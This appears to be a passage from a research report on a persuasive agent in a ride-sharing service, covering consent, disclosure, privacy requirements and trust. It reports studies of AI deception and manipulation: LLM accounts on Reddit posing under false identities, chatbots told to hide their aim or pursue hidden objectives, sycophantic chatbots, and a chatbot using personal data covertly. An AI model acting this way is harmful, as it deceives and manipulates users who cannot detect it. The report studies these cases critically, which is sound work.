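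Asking for consent to each message defeats its own purpose here, though it looks like the most respectful form, because "May I give you another reason?" is already a second request that the rider has to refuse. *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025) cites an argument by the legal scholars Richards and Hartzog that requests for consent should be infrequent and that the risks should be vivid. A question on every trip is frequent, and the risk of hearing one more message is never vivid, because any harm comes from many messages adding up.

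Whether the second request wrongs the rider depends partly on what she meant by refusing. She declined a walk, but she may have been willing to hear why it mattered. Most people would not feel wronged if a neighbour replied, "It's just that Mr Ellis needs the seat to get to the clinic." But a neighbour would not do this twice a day, or mention Mr Ellis on Monday and the environment on Tuesday to see which reason worked.

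Persistence can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. If each appeal has a 20% chance of success regardless of earlier ones, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In practice the chance would change as riders grew irritated or tired, but a yes on the fifth attempt is still poor evidence that the rider wants to walk.

The ride-sharing agent's second request is hard to drop because the bandit learns only from the replies to it. The operator could instead put an approved reason into the first request and treat the answer as final for that trip. The rider would then have the relevant fact before she decides, and would only have to refuse once. She would also hear reasons for walks she would have accepted without any, but this seems a small drawback.

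### Whether disclosure weakens influence

Consent requires the operator to tell people about the influence, which might make the influence stop working. If it did, operators would have a strong motive for secrecy. Researchers first tested this with defaults, the options that apply unless a person chooses otherwise. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which tells doctors what treatment a patient wants near death. The form came with answers already ticked, either for comfort or for prolonging life. The participants were university alumni and *New York Times* readers. (The article gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.)

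People who learnt about the defaults only afterwards chose comfort in 46.9% of their decisions about specific treatments when comfort was the default, and in 30.2% when prolonging life was. Among those whom the researchers warned beforehand, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%. The warning reduced the gap between the two defaults from about 17 percentage points to about 10. When everyone then filled in a blank form, a gap of 11 points remained among those told afterwards and about 8 among those told beforehand.

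Participants knew their default had been chosen at random, yet many still followed it on a question about their own death. Loewenstein and colleagues take this as good news, since it means a default need not rely on deceit. It is less encouraging for anyone who hoped disclosure would protect people.

Later studies mostly find that defaults still work when they are disclosed. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, with a standardised difference of 0.12. This difference disappeared under most corrections for publication bias, and when the analysis included only studies that had a group without any nudge. About 88% of the results concerned defaults and only two studies took place in the field, so the review provides little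 evidence about appeals to sympathy. *Transparent by choice* reported two studies with 364 people, in which disclosure increased compliance with a default when the company seemed to volunteer it. If candour persuades people, an operator could use disclosure itself as a way to persuade them.

People can dispute what is said in a conversation, so disclosure might work differently there, depending on what it reveals. Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference. Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language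 Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI than when they were labelled as coming from a human.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the effects of telling people that they are talking to an AI and of also telling them its purpose. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Another group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its aim. Their attitudes moved by 6.3 points. The label alone probably didn't reduce the shift because it told people nothing new. At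 least 98% in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI, but this duty does not cover the chatbot's purpose.

People who learn that a campaign has told its chatbot to hide its aim may distrust even sound arguments, so we can't assume that the 6.3 points are legitimate persuasion and the rest manipulation. Still, the result shows that many people would have responded differently had they known what the chatbot was for, which is a good reason not to infer that they consented just because they kept talking.

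General warnings about an AI's behaviour may not be enough either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it. It did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. People can apparently be influenced by a chatbot even when they believe it flatters its users.

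The largest reduction came from disclosure during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them had an interface that marked manipulative wording in the replies, named the tactic and explained which hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. The researchers had set the objective themselves, whereas a tool for users of a commercial chatbot would have to infer it.

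These results suggest that the van service would do better to attach an explanation to the message, such as "We chose this reason because you have accepted it before," than to put a line in its terms of service, which is closer to the general warnings that did little. None of these experiments tested such an explanation on an appeal that was true and kindly meant. Some riders might well accept the appeal after reading the explanation, and their agreement would then count for more as consent.

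### Persuasion without consent on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Accounts run by language models posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, a model first used the target's earlier posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

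According to the researchers' draft paper, the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters. Personalised comments succeeded in about 18% of cases and generic ones in about 17%, so the guesses about people's lives added very little. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that it had broken their rules against undisclosed AI and caused users psychological harm. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

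The users had consented to the goal of being persuaded, and the forum's rules amounted to consent to certain kinds of appeal from certain kinds of speaker. An invented account of rape fell outside that consent. People award deltas partly because a stranger's experience is evidence, and here there was no experience. A person's permission matters even when she would have reached the same opinion without the deception, so it is no defence that an AI label might have changed few minds, as the experiments on labels suggest.

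The instructions to the model that profiled users also stated that the users had given informed consent, although none had, and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. An agent's check for consent can therefore be useless if the people who deploy it can simply write that users have consented. The record of consent has to come from the users.

### Consent as a continuing conversation

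A single agreement has to anticipate everything, so an operator might do better to keep talking with the user about what she wants. Singh compares this to relational contracts in business, which let the parties renegotiate because no contract can cover every eventuality. Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, develops the idea for software that supports healthier habits. When a user does not follow a plan, the agent asks why and uses the answer to update its picture of her goals and circumstances. It might then suggest a walk with friends instead of a visit to the gym.

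In the van app, such a question could replace the second appeal. A rider who declines could tap "too far", "bad weather", "not today" or "don't ask again". If walking hurts her knee, her answer can teach the agent to stop asking.

In Chen's focus groups, people often felt judged or guilty when the agent probed their values, and some found explicit mentions of values passive-aggressive. In a larger experiment, open questions let people explain themselves more fully but took more effort and made the conversation less pleasant. Multiple-choice questions were easier to use, though they may miss reasons that the designer did not expect. A rider waiting at the kerb should probably get the multiple-choice version, with the option of giving no reason.

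Conversation does not remove the original puzzle, because an agent that has changed a rider's preferences will hear the changed ones when it asks. The operator can reduce the problem by recording what she first said and showing it to her from time to time: "In March you said you would walk up to 200 metres. We now suggest up to 350. Keep this, go back, or stop?" She can then compare the two limits, which would not be easy from memory. Defaults affect even people who know about them, so if she ignores the question, the limit she set in March should apply.

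## Privacy requirements for an agent that learns what moves people

An operator has to keep a rider's answers to remind her in June of the limit she set in March. The bandit also records her refusals and which appeals then got her to accept. Even if the rider has agreed to all this, her agreement may not specify who else can see the records, what the operator may infer from them, or which messages the agent may base on them. Engineers settle these matters by writing privacy requirements, the conditions a system must meet to protect the people whose information it handles.

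"Respect riders' privacy" is too vague to be a useful requirement, because a program has no way to test it. A testable one would be that no message to a rider may reveal a fact about another rider's health unless that other rider has permitted it. In logical notation:

SentTo(*m*, *x*) ∧ Reveals(*m*, *f*) ∧ About(*f*, *y*) ∧ HealthFact(*f*) ∧ *x* ≠ *y* ∧ ¬Permitted(*y*, *f*, *x*) → Blocked(*m*)

The rule blocks a message to one rider if it reveals a health fact about another rider who has not permitted the recipient to learn it. To apply the rule, the program needs an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that lists the kinds of thing in a domain and how they relate. If the ontology classes wheelchair use as disability information, and disability information as health information, the rule covers wheelchair use without mentioning it.

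Such a rule can fail when a permission is missing. OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, treats a missing fact as unknown, not false, so a checker that relied on OWL alone would not block a message just because it found no permission. The designer has to make the checker treat a missing permission as a refusal. The rule can also fail if the checker misjudges what a message reveals. The ride-sharing agent's sentences are prewritten, so a designer can label each one in advance. If a language model composes the messages, a second program has to judge what each one reveals, and it will sometimes be wrong.

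### What existing vocabularies cover

In *A Core Ontology for Privacy Requirements Engineering*, Gharib and Mylopoulos (2018) built the ontology COPri because most earlier work treated privacy as a special case of security and missed some of its essential features. For example, a van company can keep every intruder out of its database and still violate a passenger's privacy by telling the person in the next seat about her illness.

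*GDPR-inspired IoT Ontology enabling Semantic Interoperability, Federation of Deployments and Privacy-Preserving Applications* (2020) covers the GDPR's main requirements for capturing and sharing data from Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as connected sensors and watches. It leaves the context in which a device captures data to future work, but context can determine how sensitive the data are. For example, a location reading from a cancer clinic reveals much more than one from a supermarket.

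Ogunniye and Kökciyan, in *A Survey on Understanding and Representing Privacy Requirements in the Internet-of-Things* (2023), reviewed the privacy requirements that ontologies for internet-connected devices represent. Nobody can consider a separate consent request from every device, so they were interested in privacy assistants, programs that help people make privacy decisions. They argue that recent work has concentrated on the technical side of privacy, and that an assistant also needs to represent social aspects such as social trust. For example, a person may want her sister, but not her landlord, to know where she is, even if both would receive the same data over the same secure connection.

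In *CONTEXT*, Ogunniye and Kökciyan show how an assistant might use this information. In their example, a tracking app shares Bob's location according to his settings. Sharing it could endanger him in some situations, so a setting he chose once will sometimes be wrong. They propose that one agent represent Bob and another represent whoever wants the data, and that the two exchange arguments. If an ambulance service asked for Bob's location at night, his agent might object that he shares nothing after ten o'clock, and the other might reply that he has called for help. In *Contextual Integrity for Augmentation-based Privacy Reasoning*, they add that such a dialogue can give the agents justifications for the outcome. Someone still has to decide beforehand that emergencies take priority over Bob's usual hours.

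### Contextual integrity

The ontology in Ogunniye and Kökciyan's project represents contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, privacy does not require that information stay secret. It requires that information flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Five parameters describe a flow. Here they describe a rider telling the van company that she uses a wheelchair:

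- **sender:** the rider;
- **recipient:** the company;
- **subject:** the rider, who is the person the information concerns;
- **type of information:** her mobility;
- **transmission principle:** the condition under which the information passes, in this case that the company uses it to send a suitable van.

Changing any one parameter can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The company would violate the norm by passing the same fact to her employer, which changes the recipient, or by selling it, which changes the transmission principle. Consent is only one transmission principle. A doctor may have to report an infectious disease whether or not the patient agrees. Clicking to accept a long privacy policy also does not make every flow it describes appropriate.

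Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is harder to apply to new practices, because people have not yet developed norms for them. For example, there is no settled expectation about what a van company may learn from passengers' refusals to walk. Nissenbaum proposes comparing the new flow of information with established ones and asking how it affects people's interests, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Public transport exists to get people where they need to go, so a driver clearly needs their addresses. The case for recording which appeals persuade passengers is weaker, though an operator could reply that more shared trips would let it carry more people.

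### Four flows in the van service

| Type of information | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Principle that riders would probably expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability and age | Rider | Operator | Rider | Used for fares, access and safety |
| Walking habits | Rider, through her answers | Agent | Rider | Used to avoid unsuitable requests |
| Persuasion profile | No one; the agent infers it | Agent | Rider | None yet |
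| A fellow rider's need | Agent | Rider asked to walk | Fellow rider | Shared only if the fellow rider agrees |

Sundaresan and colleagues report that Wilson's service offers discounted fares to older and disabled people. Their app does not suggest walking to riders whose disability it has on record. Both uses benefit the person who supplied the information. Deleting the disability record would make the agent more intrusive, because it would start asking people to make walks they cannot manage. The record becomes a problem if the agent uses it to tell someone else that a disabled passenger needs help.

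Records of a rider's walking habits reveal more as they accumulate, even if they look harmless. If she accepted 300-metre walks all spring and now refuses 100-metre ones, she may be injured, ill or pregnant. If she refuses only after dark, she may be afraid of someone on her street. The agent needs a recent estimate of how far she will walk, not a dated history of every refusal.

In 2010, Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles warned that a persuasion profile could serve almost any end. A charity, a political campaign or a fraudster could use the fact that a rider gives in when someone mentions children. Sundaresan and colleagues suggest that future work go further and estimate each rider's social value orientation, roughly how selfish or altruistic she is, when she signs up. They also suggest letting riders play in teams, because social pressure would work especially well on those who tend to conform.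 To apply that pressure selectively, an agent would need a record of who conforms.

Contextual integrity does not fit the persuasion profile well, because the framework evaluates information passed from a sender to a recipient, and the agent inferred the profile itself. The rider answered a question about a walk, and the agent used her answers to estimate what persuades her. A designer can treat this inference as a new flow, since the type of information has changed. But the profile can affect the rider even if it never leaves the agent, because the agent uses it to persuade her.

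### A senior citizen in a six-seat van

The fellow rider faces a different risk. In the agent's example message, the rider being persuaded would be "helping a senior citizen with their trip". The message gives no name, but the van holds at most six passengers, so she will share it with no more than five others. If only one of them looks over 65, she will know whom the message meant. She could already see that person's age, but now she also knows that she walked in the rain for their sake, and could blame them for it.

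The agent also appeals to riders by mentioning other passengers' illness or neurodiversity. These are often invisible, so a message about them discloses something new. Nearly all the focus-group participants used the service two to five times a week, so regular passengers are likely to meet again. Suppose a rider is told that she would be helping an ill person on Monday, when she travels with Ana, Ben and Carl, and again on Thursday, when she travels with Carl, Dee and Ed. She would probably guess that the ill person is Carl, because he is on both trips, and he would suffer the suspicion even if she were wrong.

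Two standard ways of hiding a person in data do not work here. The first, *k*-anonymity, requires that a description fit at least *k* people. In this van *k* can never exceed five, and if all five of the others were ill, the message would meet the requirement but still reveal something true about each of them. The second adds random errors so that nobody can be sure a given statement is true. To use it in an appeal, the agent would sometimes have to lie by inventing an ill passenger to get someone to walk.

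An operator can cite accurate totals to appeal to riders without deceiving them or disclosing anything about an individual, as in "Last week, walks to shared stops let us accept 40 more trips." This gives the rider a relevant reason to walk. It is less vivid than an appeal about one person, so it might persuade fewer people, but no trial has compared the two on van passengers.

### Decisional privacy

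Suppose the agent writes to a rider, "You go to the diabetes clinic every Tuesday. Walking to the stop would help your blood sugar." The van company holds her destinations lawfully, because it drives her there. The message doesn't disclose her illness to anyone else, and its medical claim may well be correct. Many riders would still feel that the company had meddled in something that was none of its business.

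The company has violated what philosophers call decisional privacy, meaning freedom from unwanted interference in one's choices. The idea is familiar from US constitutional law, where the Supreme Court relied on privacy in 1965 to strike down a ban on married couples' use of contraceptives. Beate Roessler distinguishes it from informational privacy, which is control over information about oneself, and from the privacy of one's home. In 2019 Marjolein Lanzing applied decisional privacy to self-tracking devices, arguing that their personalised recommendations can violate both it and informational privacy together.

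Decisional privacy differs from freedom from manipulation. A colleague who gives a woman excellent reasons to have a second child may not be manipulating her, but he is intruding, whether or not she changes her mind. An agent can therefore breach decisional privacy with a true, relevant message that the rider ignores.

Critics such as Ruth Gavison have objected that interfering with someone's choices is a matter of liberty, and that calling it a privacy issue confuses two values. The objection has some force, since a compulsory seat belt limits a driver's choices without seeming to invade her privacy. But the two values are hard to separate for a persuasive agent, because it uses what it knows about a person to intervene in her decisions. Contextual integrity can forbid the message about blood sugar because the rider shared destinations to arrange trips. It is less clear that the theory could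 forbid sending the same advice to every rider, which uses no personal data.

Decisional privacy need not forbid public-health posters, because a poster addresses everyone and people can walk past it. Whether a message intrudes also depends on what the person has asked for. Someone who installs a fitness coach has asked for comments on her exercise, whereas someone who books a van has asked for a ride. The van's operator may reasonably discuss where the van stops and how a detour affects others, but by this standard it should drop its appeal to the rider's own health unless she has asked for such messages. The focus-group participant whose doctor wanted her to walk more might ask for them.

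### How much personal data add to persuasion

Some riders might accept a little intrusion if it greatly improved the service. Whether collecting personal data is proportionate therefore depends partly on how much more persuasive the data make the agent. Measuring this requires comparing the same agent with and without the data, because comparing a personalised agent with a human does not isolate the effect of the data.

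Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on this subject, in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues matched 900 people in the United States with either a human or GPT-4 to debate social and political issues. Gizmodo reported that some opponents received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time, excluding ties, when it had these details, and about as persuasive as a human when it did not. Many readers concluded that personal data explained GPT-4's advantage.

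The direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data is weaker evidence. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, corrected a calculation error in that comparison. Personal data raised GPT-4's effect by an estimated 48.7% in relative terms, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference is no longer statistically significant (*P* = 0.07, where the article had reported 0.04). Salvi and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of people in each condition. It is therefore unclear whether the data helped a lot, a little or not at all.

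*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, estimated the effect of personalisation more precisely. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included these and nine demographic and political details, and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive reply for a person with those details. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No single method added more than one point.

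The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include a very small effect. Their debates also followed a fixed structure and involved Americans, so personalisation may have mattered more there. But the estimate of 0.43 points is based on far more people, and it implies that personal data increased the effect by only about a twentieth.

Older results were similar. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's attributes were no more persuasive than its untailored ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warned that this might be a lower bound on the benefit of tailoring, because better models or methods could find an advantage. The 2025 experiments used newer models and found a small advantage.

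Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, adding 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. This is mildly encouraging for a van operator who wants to replace appeals about individuals with figures about the service. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, so the operator would have to supply the figures and check that the agent keeps to them.

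Personal data may matter more for persuading people to walk than for persuading them about politics, because a good argument about taxes can suit most people, while the right walk depends on a person's knees and street. But in the Fitbit trial, prompts matched to a questionnaire did no better than random ones, and only the bandit algorithm, which learnt from what people did, produced a clear gain. In simulation, the ride-sharing agent did hardly better when it started from a rider's age, gender and stated preferences than when it started untrained. Data on what people do therefore seems more useful to an agent than what they report about themselves.

 

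### Agents that remember earlier conversations

Vonschallen and colleagues divide an agent's knowledge into knowledge of itself (such as its role and personality), of the user, and of the context. They propose limiting what an agent knows as one way to prevent manipulation.

They tested part of this idea in April and May 2025. Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, in *Knowledge is power?* (2026), had 113 people talk with Charlie, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o-mini and appeared as a robot. Participants divided a fixed amount among three options, for example six hours among cardio, strength and flexibility training. Charlie argued for whichever option had received least, and participants could then change their answer. The researchers measured the change as a share of the largest possible increase:

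(final amount − initial amount) / (maximum amount − initial amount)

Someone who moved from one hour of cardio to five, out of six, would score 4/5, or 80%. The average score was 6.4% when Charlie had only basic instructions and 11.0% when it also had information about the user: demographic details, interest in the topic, transcripts of earlier conversations, and the score on a questionnaire about how readily the user conforms to others. The researchers told Charlie to use this information only implicitly, so that it would not seem intrusive. This is the wrong way to protect privacy, because it hides the intrusion from the user instead of preventing it.

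Memory clearly changed what Charlie wrote. About 48% of its messages contained personalised arguments when it had information about the user, compared with 18% when it did not, and it drew on earlier conversations for 40% of the personalised messages. Charlie also appeared more persuasive with memory, but that result is less certain. The two groups contained only 20 and 23 people, the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers call their results preliminary. They also supplied the transcripts and the questionnaire data together, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The session lasted about 53 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that remembers someone for years.

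Another group used a version of Charlie that had no personal data about them but had details of the training plans, menus and investments on offer. The average was 9.3%. The groups are too small to rank, but the result suggests that an agent can become more persuasive without personal data. Without these details of what was on offer, Charlie invented things, such as smoothies that were not on the menu.

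In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-3.5 urge a fictional patient to attend physiotherapy. The patient gave the same four replies each time, ranging from "I am not in the mood for physiotherapy" to a suspicion of flu. When they told the model that the patient was 85 and had been an administrative assistant, it sometimes mentioned her "active past" or playing with grandchildren, though it had no information that she had any. A little personal data can thus lead a model to make further guesses about a person, and those guesses may hurt them.

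Twenty-seven people then rated five of the dialogues. Knowledge of the user had a small indirect effect on how persuasive they found the agent, because it made the agent seem more assertive and expressive. However, the paper's text and table disagree about which dialogue had this knowledge. The text gives it a number that, in the table, refers to the dialogue with facts about physiotherapy and the time of day. If the same mistake affected the analysis, the small effect came from those facts instead.

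### A robot coach that asks before it speaks

Even a modest gain might justify using personal data if people had real control over it. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), showed 200 people four short videos of a coaching session. In each, a robot told a human coach what it had inferred from the client's activity tracker and calendar: that she had exercised on Friday morning, and that her "date night" on Tuesday might have included intimate activity. Viewers imagined themselves as the client and rated from 1 to 7 how appropriately the robot had treated their privacy.

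| Before the session, the robot told the client | It asked permission to share | It spoke in the session | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data it had analysed | No | Unprompted | 2.77 |
| What it had inferred | No | When the coach asked | 2.94 |
| Which data it had analysed | Yes | When the coach asked | 4.17 |
| What it had inferred | Yes | Unprompted | 4.75 |

Asking permission raised the average rating across the videos by about 1.6 points, explaining the inferences by 0.4 and speaking unprompted by 0.2. The effects of explaining and speaking unprompted were not statistically significant, and the researchers could not fully separate them because they used only four of the eight possible combinations. The effect of permission is large enough to take seriously, although viewers were judging someone else's data in a staged video.

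The client in the videos always allowed the robot to share everything, so the coach learnt the same facts whether or not the robot had asked. In terms of contextual integrity, only the transmission principle differed. Viewers knew that the client had already given the robot access to her tracker, but they did not consider this general permission enough. Nearly all of them wanted the robot to ask before the session. Half wanted it to ask again during the session, and just one person wanted it to ask only during the session, in front of the coach.

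The same result should worry designers a little, because asking for permission made people more comfortable and slightly more trusting without keeping any information back. An operator could raise its ratings by adding a button that nearly everyone presses without thinking. A better measure of control would include how many people refuse and whether the system then does what they asked.

### Profiling and special categories of data

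The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, behaviour or health. A persuasion profile fits this definition once the agent links its scores to a rider's account. The operator of a European van service would therefore need a legal ground for the profile, and would have to tell riders its purpose and give them a copy on request. The operator could collect only the data it needed for that purpose, so the small effect of demographic data may make collecting it hard to justify legally as well as ethically.

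A rider can object to profiling that rests on the operator's legitimate interests or public tasks. The operator must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override hers. If the profiling is for direct marketing, it must always stop. Asking a rider to walk to a stop probably doesn't count as marketing, because the operator isn't selling anything. She would then have only the weaker right, which the operator can override.

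Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A suggestion that the rider can decline is unlikely to qualify. But Sundaresan and colleagues imagine awarding riders "karma points" for accepting walks, which would give them priority for convenient pickups. If points determined who reached work or dialysis on time, the restriction could well apply.

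The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, religious beliefs, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age is not on the list, but disability normally counts as data about health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules also cover data that reveal such facts indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation. A van service's records of regular trips to a dialysis clinic or a mosque may likewise reveal protected facts, even if the service never asks about health or religion.

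A record that a rider responds to appeals about the environment probably falls outside the special categories of personal data. If a language model discovered that appeals to Christian charity worked on her, the record would probably fall within them, because it would suggest her religion. The appeal that mentions an ill passenger is the clearest case, because it discloses one person's health to another. The operator would realistically need the ill passenger's explicit consent. None of these rules limits the subjects that an agent may raise with a user, so they protect decisional privacy only where it overlaps with the use of data.

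### Requirements that the evidence supports

| Requirement | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Use disability data only for fares, access and withholding unsuitable suggestions | Each use of the field matches a listed purpose |
| Never describe a fellow passenger in an appeal | The message carries no label for a fact about an individual |
| Raise only subjects that belong to the service or that the rider has invited | The appeal is on the general list or on her own |
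| Keep the persuasion profile off until the rider turns it on, and delete it when she turns it off | An active permission exists before each use |
| Keep the profile inside the service and let old answers expire | No export is possible, and each answer has a deletion date |
| Tell the rider when the profile has determined the choice of appeal | The message includes the explanation |
| Add personal data only if they measurably improve the service | A trial with and without the data is on file |

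The rule against describing fellow passengers has the firmest basis, because it follows from the size of the van and doesn't depend on experimental evidence. The robot study supports asking before each new use of the profile, but asking on every trip would tire riders, so one clear setting that they can change is probably better. Software can check that an appeal uses only subjects on the permitted list, but people have to write the list, and riders should have a say in it.

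The last requirement is the easiest to postpone, because operators tend to collect data first and look for a use later. A trial would not take long. Suppose riders accept half of the suggestions they receive, and the operator hopes that using their age will raise this to 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 9,800 suggestions that use age and as many that don't. Wilson receives about 20,000 requests a month, so the trial would take a month if every request led to a suggestion. In practice it would take longer, because some riders never receive a suggestion and others answer many times. If the trial shows no benefit, the operator should stop using age to choose suggestions and keep it only for the discount.

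## Ability, benevolence and integrity: a model of trust

A rider cannot check most of these requirements herself. She cannot tell whether the operator deletes her old answers, whether a senior citizen is really waiting, or whether the app offered the nearest safe stop or just the one that suited the van. If she walks anyway, she is probably trusting someone, but it is not obvious whom, or whether it can be a program.

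Sundaresan and colleagues take their account of trust from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They were writing about colleagues and managers, when many American companies were replacing supervisors with self-directed teams. Earlier researchers had often confused trust with its causes and its results, so the model treats the three separately.

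### How the model works

Suppose a new rider in Wilson receives her first suggestion, which is to walk 250 metres to a shared stop on a wet evening. In the model, her decision has six parts:

- **Propensity to trust:** some people trust strangers readily and others hardly ever. This trait is stable, and it matters most at the start, when she knows nothing about the service.
- **Perceived trustworthiness:** she forms a view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.
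- **Trust:** her propensity and her view of the other party make her more or less willing to be vulnerable to it. She risks nothing by being willing.
- **Perceived risk:** she considers what she could gain or lose for reasons other than the character of the trusted party, such as the rain, the dark and how strict her employer is about lateness.
- **Taking the risk:** if her trust exceeds the perceived risk, she walks.
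- **Feedback:** the result changes her view of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity, and so affects her trust next time.

In symbols, trust is *T* = *f*(*P*, *A*, *B*, *I*), where *P* is a person's propensity to trust and *A*, *B* and *I* are the ability, benevolence and integrity she perceives in the other party. She acts if *T* > *R*, where *R* is the risk she perceives. Mayer and colleagues do not specify *f* or a scale for comparing trust with risk, so the inequality illustrates the decision but cannot predict it.

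Mayer and colleagues settled on the three qualities after reviewing 23 earlier accounts, which named between one and ten. Ability means the skills that give someone influence in a particular domain. A company may trust an analyst with its figures but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is the truster's belief that the other party keeps to principles she finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a firm may consistently pursue profit at all costs, a principle few of its customers would accept. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle named similar grounds for believing a speaker: intelligence, character and goodwill.

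How an outcome affects the rider's trust depends on how she explains it. If the van comes ten minutes late, she may think less of the operator's ability. If she learns that the app left out a nearer stop, she may instead doubt the operator's benevolence or integrity. Better route planning will not restore her trust in the second case, because it only improves the operator's ability.

### Cooperation, confidence, predictability and reliance

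People often cooperate without trust, so a rising acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that riders trust an operator's agent. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. People also cooperate when they have no alternative, and most of Wilson's riders have no car.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "confidence" to mean relying on something without considering alternatives. Most people, for example, leave home each morning without a weapon and never consider taking one. A rider who taps "accept" from habit is confident in this sense, whereas one who has considered that the van may not come, and walks anyway, is trusting. Trust also requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they don't tell him.

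Reliance is broader than trust, because a person relies on anything her plans depend on, whatever her reasons. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Munindar Singh and Roger Mayer, one of the model's creators, criticise a review of 65 articles that defined trust in AI as a kind of reliance. They object that people may rely on a system only because they have no alternative, and that the definition does not help anyone find out why people rely on a system.

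These distinctions affect what an operator should measure. Mayer and colleagues recommend asking people how willing they are to be vulnerable, separately observing whether they take the risk, and treating monitoring as evidence that they have not taken it. A rider who accepts a shared stop but stays indoors until the map shows the van at the corner has cooperated without risking much. The acceptance rate would count her the same as a rider who set off at once.

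### Levels, time and control

In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis clarified that the concepts in their model, which had described one person's trust in another, were also meant to apply to groups and organisations. For example, a rider can trust a transit authority, which can in turn trust a software supplier.

The three researchers also said that people can judge ability and integrity fairly quickly, partly from reputation, but need experience of a relationship to judge benevolence. They offered this as a reason why laboratory studies often fail to separate benevolence from integrity, since the participants have only just met. A single session with a chatbot is similarly weak evidence of whether users would come to think it benevolent.

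When people don't trust someone enough to accept a risk, controls such as contracts, inspections and penalties can reduce the risk to a level they will accept. The promise of a door pickup does this for a rider who is unsure about walking. But very strong controls can prevent trust from developing, because people credit good behaviour to the control. If Wilson fined its operator for every missed pickup, riders would mainly credit reliable service to the fines. Some philosophers go further and hold that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

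For the riders in Wilson, a firm guarantee seems worth some loss of trust, because someone who needs to get to dialysis gains more from a pickup she can enforce than from thinking well of the operator.

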